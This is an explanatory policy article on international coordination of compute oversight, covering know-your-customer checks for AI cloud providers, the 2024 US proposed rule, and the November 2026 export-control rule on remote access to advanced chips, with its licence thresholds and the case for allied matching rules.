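# International coordination on compute oversight: aligning a national customer-check rule with allied and multilateral export controls

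## Customer checks for rented computing power, and why borders limit them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which many organisations rent over a network without owning any. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI systems, or to stop someone from building them, can therefore require compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips, to identify their customers. Banks have had to follow such know-your-customer (KYC) rules for decades.

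The customer, the customer's owners, the provider and the chips may all be in different countries, and a national know-your-customer (KYC) rule for compute covers only some of them. International coordination on compute oversight is an attempt to close that gap by aligning one country's customer checks with other countries' laws and with export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive technology abroad. Most of the proposals so far are American, as are most of the chip designs.

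### Why developers rent, and what a provider can see

Developers rent computing power because training requires so much hardware. The computing used in a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite a 55-million-fold growth in training compute since 2010 and put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, at about $50 million. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, working at about a third of their top speed. Few companies can buy that much equipment, and fewer can keep it in use afterwards. Developers therefore rent it as "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which the provider supplies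 the machines and the customer runs its own software on them.

A rule about customers could miss some of the largest AI companies, which run their own data centres or have an exclusive partnership with a large cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the rule to cover in-house use as well, so that a company cannot avoid it on the grounds that it is not a customer.

How much a provider knows about the work on its machines varies widely. The table follows Heim and colleagues' classification, which draws on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies.

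| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | name, billing address, card data, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records for hardware | chip type and number, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
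| Measurements inside each machine | how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | code, training data, model settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Billing records are enough for a rough estimate of a customer's compute budget in FLOP, which is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they usually reach, and the hours of use. This budget is a ceiling for any single training run. The final run may use much less, since developers also run many trials, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use can be two to four times what the final run takes.

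Verifying what a customer uses the chips for is much harder. The customer can declare a purpose, but the provider cannot look at the code to check, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make looking technically impossible. Patterns of power use and network traffic help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but network traffic cannot show whether a biology model is for vaccines or for weapons. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads at MIT reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. They add that researchers mostly produced this kind of data by running the workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

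As the table shows, customers can fake much of the information about who they are, though hardly their chip-hours. This makes it difficult to base a rule on identity. To catch a false name or a hidden owner, a provider needs company registers, bank records and sometimes investigators, and for a foreign customer most of these are abroad.

### A design for compute, borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim, then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were the first to work out know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI compute in detail, in a 2023 paper. Microsoft had already called for something similar, and a 2021 presidential order had told the US Commerce Department to write identity checks for cloud customers in general, to counter hackers. The paper turned this idea into a procedure for only the largest AI projects.

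The customer check proposed by Egan and Heim begins with a threshold in total FLOP. They suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered a handful of projects when they wrote and more each year after. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms might call for a lower threshold, because developers would get the same capability from less compute, and better defences against misuse might justify a higher one.

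A customer above the threshold must give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number, along with the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity documents of its key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner, under a definition the paper takes from US financial rules, is a person who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider checks this information against government registers, asks in broad terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, looks into whoever sublets it.

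A customer may start small and cross the threshold later as its compute use adds up. The provider keeps a running total, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, it loses access. Egan and Heim doubt that this will happen often, because they expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it from the start. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also tend to go through a sales team anyway.

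The provider's next duty is to report customers who fit high-risk profiles defined by the government. These profiles could include organisations on US sanctions and export-control lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, customers whose money has no clear source, and requests for much more compute than the most advanced existing models needed. Finally, the government can direct a provider to pause or stop its service. For a regulator, this is the main advantage of renting over selling, because the provider keeps control of a rented chip and can switch off access at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country is out of reach.

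American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers soon learned to split their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could likewise split a training project across several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, though US competition law may restrict this. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, so that they can spot a customer with enough chips to pass the threshold in a normal training period, even if it leaves before doing so. Both remedies fail if the customer's other provider is in a country without the rule.

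US regulators also did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston produced a sharp rise in reports. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a far lighter burden for compute. That seems fair given how few customers their threshold would affect, but only as long as the rule stays limited to the largest users.

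### The American proposal of January 2024

The rule that the US government later drafted was much wider. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs controls on civilian technology with military uses, published it for public comment in January 2024. The preamble, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024), traces the rule to two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers for attacks and switch to others before investigators can trace them. It called for identity checks, record-keeping and a power to restrict particular foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, his general order on AI, added duties concerning foreign resellers and reports on large training runs.

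The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required every American IaaS provider to keep a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses for the customer and its beneficial owners, and verify their identities. It would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify the programme to Commerce every year. None of these duties would have applied if the customer and all its beneficial owners turned out to be American.

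A foreign company can rent computing capacity from an American provider and rent it out again. According to the proposal's preamble, these resellers might not record who their customers are, which would leave American investigators with nobody to serve with a demand for names. The proposal would have required American providers to use their contracts to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own customer identification programme. Providers would also have had to give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days of learning that a reseller had not fixed known faults.

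Reports on AI training would go through the same chain. A provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce once it knew that a foreign person was training, or could be training, a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. A reseller would have 15 days to tell its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip model and the precautions against theft of the trained model. The text gave no figure for "large", and Commerce intended to set the technical conditions in later rules.

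The fourth part, "special measures", would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a foreign jurisdiction with a significant number of resellers or customers involved in malicious activity. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. That delay is a problem with hackers who can change servers in an afternoon, but less of a problem with developers who need tens of thousands of chips in one place.

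The proposal covered many small customers that the 2023 design left out, but it missed some of the largest. It applied to foreign accounts of any size, including free trials, unless Commerce granted an exemption, so the argument that only a few rich companies would bear the cost no longer held. It did not cover American developers with American owners, however large their models, and Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers at frontier scale for that reason. Its reach abroad was also limited because the duties fell on US persons, meaning citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A foreign cloud company that had its own chips and no American supplier of capacity was not covered.

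### What became of the rule and the orders

The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft rule seems to have stalled. There is no public sign that the department issued a final version or formally withdrew the draft. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the text as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy it collected in March 2025.

The customer-check rule has lost part of its legal basis. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to *Two Weeks In*, a review of the new administration's technology policy by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile identify the revoking provision as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025. Executive Order 13984 appears to have survived. A 2025 presidential message to Congress, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives as *Taking Additional Steps with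 Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still cites it among the orders that shape the national emergency over foreign hacking, and no revocation has come to light since. If so, Commerce could still finish the identity checks and special measures under that 2021 order. The reports on large training runs, the part of the rule about AI, would need a new order or some other authority.

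Customer checks have returned as conditions on chip sales. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how the Trump administration applies KYC requirements country by country or case by case. Many of them resemble the terms of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden presidency that the Trump administration declined to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets terms for selling some advanced chips to China, includes one such requirement: the final recipient must run "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. At the end of 2026, the United States seems to have no general rule requiring compute providers to identify their customers,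 but a growing number of specific requirements attached to chip sales.

### The vocabulary of export controls

Customer checks now come attached to hardware, so the terms of hardware control matter. BIS administers the American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which continue to apply to an item after it leaves the country. If an American company ships a controlled chip to Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends the chip on to Thailand, that is a reexport, and the EAR still apply although neither party is American. If the buyer instead sells the chip to another company in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer. Any of the three may need a licence, which is permission from BIS for a particular transaction and often carries conditions. A rented chip stays where it is while the customer uses it from elsewhere, and US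 authorities long did not treat that as an export.

Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, and for export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified items.

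A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed organisations, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The extension then applies again unless BIS has prolonged the suspension. Either way, a seller or provider who wants to comply has to know who owns the customer, which is also what a KYC rule requires them to find out.

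### One customer, four countries

A hypothetical start-up has its registered office in Singapore and is 60% owned by a holding company in China. It rents 20,000 advanced chips from a German cloud company, and the chips are in a data centre in Malaysia. This arrangement may be entirely proper. Five governments have some authority over it, namely those of Singapore, China, Germany, Malaysia and the United States, where the chips were designed.

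| Government | Facts within its reach | Powers it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore (customer) | company register, directors, local bank accounts | make the start-up open its books; punish false statements |
| China (owner) | who controls the holding company, and perhaps what it wants the compute for | give orders to the parent company |
| Germany (provider) | contract, invoices, chip-hours, log-in addresses | order the provider to check, report or cut off the customer |
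| Malaysia (chips) | import papers, electricity supply, the building itself | inspect the site; seize hardware |
| United States (chip design) | licence papers, if the chips needed a licence | refuse further chips; add a company to the Entity List |

Germany can see the most about the computing and can act fastest, since one order to the provider would end the access. But the provider knows only what the start-up tells it about its ownership and what foreign registers confirm. If the 60% holder is a front for someone else, the proof is probably in China, where the authorities have little reason to share it. Malaysian inspectors could count every chip in the hall without learning who uses them. Washington could pressure almost everyone in the table through the supply of future chips, but it does not routinely see the invoices or log-ins.

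The January 2024 proposal would have changed little here. The German company is not a US person, so it would have had no duty to check its customers. If it had rented the 20,000 chips from an American provider and sublet them, it would have counted as a foreign reseller, and the start-up's name and training plans would have reached Commerce within about a month. Only the supplier's nationality differs between the two cases. In 2021, some businesses commenting on a first outline of the rule warned that foreign customers might move to providers with headquarters outside the United States.

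Even a willing German provider might hesitate to send a customer's personal data to Washington. Several comments asked how the rule would fit with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with international obligations, so that the information required would either fall outside the law's protection or be covered by an exemption. A German regulator could disagree with this American reading of European law. The drafters evidently expected trouble getting information from abroad. Their factors for special measures against a jurisdiction include whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with it and how successful American officials have been in obtaining information there.

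### Watching frontier AI, or denying compute to a rival

Even if the five governments pooled what they know, they would still have to agree on what to look for. Two aims are easily confused here. One is to monitor the development of the most capable AI systems, wherever it happens, because such systems could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could behave in ways their makers did not intend. The other is to keep compute away from a geopolitical rival, in practice mostly China. Egan and Heim offered their scheme for both, which presumably explains much of its appeal in Washington.

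The aims lead to different treatment of the start-up in Singapore. A safety check should focus on the size of the training run, what the model may be able to do and what precautions the developer takes. The Chinese shareholding is close to irrelevant for this purpose, and a start-up with only German owners and the same order should face the same questions. If the aim is denial, ownership decides the case, and may do so even when the order would not concern a safety regulator.

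They also differ on what to do after a match. A safety regulator will often prefer the customer to stay with a provider who keeps records, because it loses sight of a customer who leaves. Egan and Heim leaned this way even on China, arguing against a blanket ban on cloud access and proposing a licence requirement only for organisations on the Entity List that want compute above the threshold. A denial policy, by contrast, aims to refuse the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) covers the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for chips in data centres serving certain foreign-headquartered customers. It states that the rule is meant to ensure existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". Safety testing and the size of training runs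 are not factors.

Possible partners will not give national security and public safety equal weight. In 2023 Egan and Heim judged that Japan might respond more to the national-security case, since it saw no need yet for further AI regulation but had worked closely with Washington on chip controls. Britain was already considering how to measure compute for the governance of foundation models, but was wary of burdening business. Those positions are three years old and may have shifted. The partners' differing interests are more durable, and China is the clearest case. Beijing could conceivably join a scheme to monitor dangerous training runs, but it has no reason to join one meant to deny it chips. A country that signed up for safety might also object if the customer records it shared were used as evidence for adding names to the Entity List.

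## The view that one country should act alone

Partners who disagree about the purpose of compute oversight could take years to settle its rules, and a government with enough leverage may prefer not to wait. The United States acted alone in November 2026. Its remote access rule covers data centres anywhere in the world and took effect without a treaty or a matching law in any other country.

### Why control of the chips might be enough

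The argument begins with the supply chain. Outside China, nearly all the chips that train leading AI models are American designs, and the factories in Taiwan that make most of them rely on American software and equipment. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods made abroad with such software or equipment. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia can therefore fall under American rules without ever entering the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the provision's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

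A condition that the United States attaches to a chip binds the first buyer, any later buyer and the company that runs the data centre, even if their governments pass no law. For anyone who wants to act alone, this removes much of the trouble of having five governments with some authority over one customer. The United States also holds the main sanction, since it can cut off future chips to a company that breaks the condition.

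Supporters add that closing the gap is urgent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for organisations that American rules bar from buying the chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". On this view, it makes little sense to stop a chip on its way to Shenzhen while the same company can use the same chip in Malaysia, and every month of talks with allies gives such companies another month of training. American policy is less absolute than Moolenaar's statement, because the Commerce Department has had terms for selling some advanced chips to China since January 2026.

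Acting alone is also fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text of the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, rather than BIS. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

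Congress has been much slower to address the same problem. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version over objections from industry and foreign governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The customer-check rule proposed in January 2024 has been pending for almost three years. If American institutions take this long to agree among themselves, a group of allies with different aims would probably take longer. The drawback of acting quickly is that companies can point out mistakes in the rule only after it binds them.

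Supporters also expect partners to adapt once a rule exists, and there is some precedent for this. The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022 without waiting for other countries. Within a year, Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, had adopted their own controls. However, they did so after negotiating with Washington, which also offered rewards. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists exemptions and incentives for countries such as these two among the main elements of a later American update. The episode is decent evidence that acting first can prompt negotiation, but weaker evidence that it makes negotiation unnecessary.

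The argument from control of chips is weakest on information. The US government can bind a company in Malaysia to a condition, but it still has to find out whether the company complies. To do that, it needs contracts, access logs and ownership records, most of which are in other countries.

### How the rule reaches a rented chip

American export law did not previously treat renting out computing capacity as exporting. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. In Wiley's reading, a data centre could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence.

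The new rule narrows that position but does not fully reverse it. It regulates the movement and use of the chip, but not the rental. Under a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, a company needs a licence to export or reexport an advanced chip, or to transfer it within a country, if it has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of compute to or for certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The data centre can be in any country. Indirect access also counts, so a licence is still needed when the customer gets the compute through a reseller.

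This is a licence requirement, not a ban, because BIS will judge applications case by case. Whether BIS can go this far without a new law is debatable. Even *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that favours controlling rented compute, says export controls "do not clearly reach" such compute and calls on Congress to settle the question.

In the preamble to its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of a recent executive order, but the chips are ordinary AI chips.) Sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country, as BIS (2026) had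 reminded exporters in guidance issued on 31 May. The new rule applies the same test to companies that use the chips remotely. BIS says it fears that these companies could train and run models that support military and intelligence work, and it names weapons development, cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer networks, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

The control covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, when the memory is sold separately. Ordinarily, a product made abroad can fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, a threshold known as the *de minimis* level, but § 744.24 has no such allowance. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. If a Taiwanese company builds covered American chips into its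 own servers, the chips still need a licence whenever someone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

### Who must know what, and when

The EAR defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer knowledge when somebody deliberately avoids finding out. A distributor that sells 5,000 chips to a new company in Johor with no website and one enormous customer cannot protect itself by not asking who the customer is. But a seller who asks proper questions and gets convincing lies probably has no knowledge, in which case § 744.24 does not require a licence. The test is what the party knows at the time of the transaction.

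The customer's headquarters are a better guide than its place of registration, because many large Chinese technology companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. The test would also catch the start-up in Singapore from the earlier example, provided that the Chinese holding company with a 60% stake is its ultimate parent. A company that moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore and had no parent company would seem to fall outside the test, whatever its founders' nationality, as would a company in which Chinese investors hold a large minority stake.

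The rule also covers later changes of use, because checking what the seller knew at delivery would achieve little if the data centre could take on any customer the next day. If a data centre buys chips for permitted customers and then starts to provide significant compute to a Chinese one, BIS treats this as a new transfer. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. Legally, this is the boldest part of the rule, because it imposes a duty on a foreign company when no chip is moving.

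A data centre that was already providing significant compute to such customers before publication has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine for a company that plans to expand, but the threat is much weaker for one that already has all the hardware it needs. BIS has also made contested claims about whether some earlier deployments were lawful.

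The 2024 proposal would not have applied to the German cloud company in the same example, which has 20,000 chips in Malaysia and the Singapore start-up as a customer. Under the remote access rule, the company has until February to get a licence if it was already serving the start-up. If the start-up came to it today, it would need the licence first. Supporters of unilateral action hoped for this change.

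No licence is necessary for "commercial recommender systems", a large category of use that covers the software online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. In BIS's view, these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares some very large and fairly ordinary businesses, but it depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which is the fact providers are least able to check. A recommender system can run on the same hardware as a language model, so a customer could declare a recommender system and train a language model instead. The provider would have little to rely on beyond the customer's word and would have a legal duty not to ignore warning signs.

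### The threshold in chips and in FLOP

A "significant" volume of compute is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or total processing performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the October 2022 controls, introduced TPP to the American rules. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). About 760 H100s reach the threshold.

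Newer hardware reaches the threshold with fewer machines. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, comes to about 2.9 million TPP based on the company's published speeds, so four racks stay under the threshold and a fifth exceeds it.

This allows about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days. Dividing the threshold by 16 turns TPP back into speed, which gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run never keeps every chip fully busy, so the estimate assumes 40% of top speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second, over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles at twice the speed, would roughly double the total.

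This is a low limit by the standards of frontier AI. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times as much. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, more than a hundred times the new threshold. But a low limit suits BIS, which is trying to deny compute for running advanced models as well as for training them, because running a finished model can take far fewer chips. The same limit would catch too many projects for a regulator who wanted to find only the few at the frontier.

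A more basic difference from the customer-check scheme that Egan and Heim proposed is that their threshold is a running total of operations, whereas the remote access rule limits speed, regardless of how long the customer uses the chips. A customer can therefore exceed one limit but not the other, as the examples below show. The examples assume H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed and set the limit on total operations at GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

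| What the customer rents | Aggregate TPP | Total FLOP | Over the speed limit? | Over the limit on the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 chips for three years | 11 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 760 chips for 90 days | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^24 | Just | No |
| 20,000 chips for one day | 316 million | 6.8 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 chips for 90 days | 316 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

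A speed limit is much easier to apply because the provider can read the number of chips off the order before the service begins, and does not need a running total or warnings as the customer approaches the limit. A patient customer could in theory get around it, as the first example shows, but few developers would spend three years training a model that will be out of date when they finish. The choice is therefore sensible for the purpose of denial. A safety regulator might still care about the patient customer, and would have less reason to worry about somebody who rents 20,000 chips for a day.

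Customers can also try to stay under either limit by splitting their orders. BIS has partly dealt with this by adding up the compute in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot treat ten linked buildings with 700 chips each as ten small services, though it apparently can if the buildings are not linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Using separate sites would seriously hamper a single large training run, which needs fast connections between chips. It would matter much less for running a finished model, because different users' requests can be processed in different places.

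How to count several customers is also unclear. Suppose a data centre serves ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each. No single company comes near the threshold, but together they use about 15.8 million TPP. BIS's preamble refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Wiley's summary uses the singular where Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. One law firm singles out the threshold and how to add up compute as subjects for public comment. A provider that wants to be safe will count all of its Chinese customers together.

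### Five countries and a warning to the rest

Unlike § 744.24, which applies only if somebody knows, or ought to realise, who will use the chips, the second main part of the rule applies regardless of such knowledge. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if every customer of the data centre is local. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may go from an approved buyer or use to a forbidden one. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Stan mentions the case of Megaspeed, which had drawn attention shortly before. US officials suspect the Singapore company of passing on Nvidia chips.

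Chips going to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are excluded from the licence requirement. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without these licences, while a German competitor there has to apply for them. The exclusion comes with a reporting duty, which falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, according to Morrison Foerster, and is monthly, according to Stan. These reports should show Washington where American companies are putting chips in five important markets, since without licences it could not otherwise follow individual shipments.

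The exclusion covers only the licence for the destination. If the American company in Malaysia rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer, § 744.24 applies to it as well. The German company's licence for Malaysia also does not determine whether it may serve such a customer later.

A smaller part of the rule covers companies that design their own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was for a data centre, and therefore subject to export controls, unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. This follows from the argument about control of the chips, because a condition on American designs is less effective if a customer can have a substitute made in the same Taiwanese factory.

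BIS will also watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export-control system. It may add foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List or impose temporary export bans on them. BIS's summary does not define "tolerate", so the term could cover a government that never inspects its data centres, or only one that knows of a breach and does nothing.

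The threats fit the view that partners adapt under pressure, since Malaysia may well police its data centres more closely to keep its supply of chips. But they also suggest that a condition attached to a chip does not really follow it everywhere, because if it did, it would not matter much whether the host government tolerated evasion. The United States can write the rule alone, but it appears to expect to need local officials to find out who breaks it, and it is trying to get their help by threatening penalties instead of making an agreement.

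### Customer checks without a customer-check programme

BIS says that to comply with § 744.24, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. That includes checking whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls the customer, even through other companies. In practice, a data centre near the threshold has to find out where each large customer has its headquarters, follow the chain of ownership to the top, and ask whether the customer is renting on behalf of somebody else. The data centre also has to repeat these checks from time to time, because a lawful service to a Swedish customer could start to need a licence if a Chinese group bought that customer.

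These are most of the steps in a know-your-customer (KYC) programme, but BIS's summary does not prescribe the programme itself. It does not list identity documents, set a way of verifying them or require a yearly certificate, all of which were in the 2024 proposal in some form. It also does not specify how far a provider must go when a foreign company register is out of date. The duty to investigate is wider than the licence requirement, because a provider must look into any Chinese ownership or control, while the licence requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A cautious provider may simply refuse anyone with a substantial Chinese shareholder.

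BIS has written more specific requirements elsewhere. Its January 2026 terms for chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), require KYC procedures by name, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and require a qualified outside laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves. A licence under § 744.24 could presumably carry similar conditions, since BIS decides each case separately, but other governments could not easily see or copy conditions set in individual licences.

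Vague due diligence may be enough for a government that wants to deny compute, since providers that fear losing future chips have a reason to be strict. But it is a poor way to collect information. A provider that finds a Chinese parent behind the Singapore start-up and turns it away has complied, and BIS's summary mentions no duty to report the refusal. The start-up can try another provider, and the US government might never learn of the first attempt. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would have reported the start-up as a high-risk customer, which would give the authorities a chance to notice repeated attempts.

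The gap is wider for the safety of AI systems. The 2024 proposal would have gathered reports on large foreign training runs. The only reporting duty in BIS's summary of the November rule concerns shipments to American companies in the five countries. A French or Japanese developer could rent 100,000 chips in Norway to train the most capable model in the world, and § 744.24 would not require anyone to ask what the model can do. Licence applications might produce some of this information about Chinese customers, but applicants will not be a representative sample, because companies with something to hide have good reason not to apply.

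The rule also leaves out Chinese customers of data centres in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, under Presidents Trump and Biden, has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil. The November controls apply to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so they do not cover a chip that an American supplier sends to a data centre in Virginia. The 2024 proposal did nearly the opposite, since it bound American providers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the Remote Access Security Act would bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls, and implementing it would require more KYC-style checks. The United States could close this gap without any other government's help.

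## The view that allies should adopt matching rules

American rules can bind a data centre in Malaysia or Finland, but local authorities are better placed to inspect its records and notice a breach. Supporters of matching rules want these countries to pass their own customer-check laws, similar enough that a customer gains little by moving between countries. Washington would have to share control over the details, and in return its partners would enforce the checks as their own law.

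### Why a shared rule might last longer

Egan and Heim accepted that a purely American scheme would have a large effect at first. They cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run, and American technology companies owned most of them. But they worried that if only American providers had to check their customers, those who valued privacy highly would over time move to countries with lighter rules, and the United States would lose both the business and the oversight. They therefore wanted diplomacy first, starting with Europe, which has about a quarter of the world's data centres, and Japan, which also has many. The United States could still threaten to withhold chips, but Egan and Heim expected the scheme to work best with "goodwill and shared purpose".

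The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule partly supports the case for matching rules. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this Biden-era licensing scheme, amid what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from industry and from American partners and allies. A new president might have dropped his predecessor's rule anyway, but the governments that could have defended a joint arrangement were among those complaining about this one. The chip controls of October 2022 are a counterexample, since Washington imposed them alone and they have survived a change of president, growing stricter, though unevenly. A rule's survival evidently depends more on support in Washington than on other governments joining it, though their participation may help maintain that support.

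The argument that matching rules improve enforcement is stronger than the argument that they make controls more durable. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists inconsistent implementation among allies as a weakness of American export controls, along with smuggling. A 2025 analysis on the website The Republic of Agora points out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control key parts of the chip supply chain. It concludes that American strategy depends either on these allies' own controls or on American rules that apply in their territory. The November 2026 rule on remote access takes the second approach.

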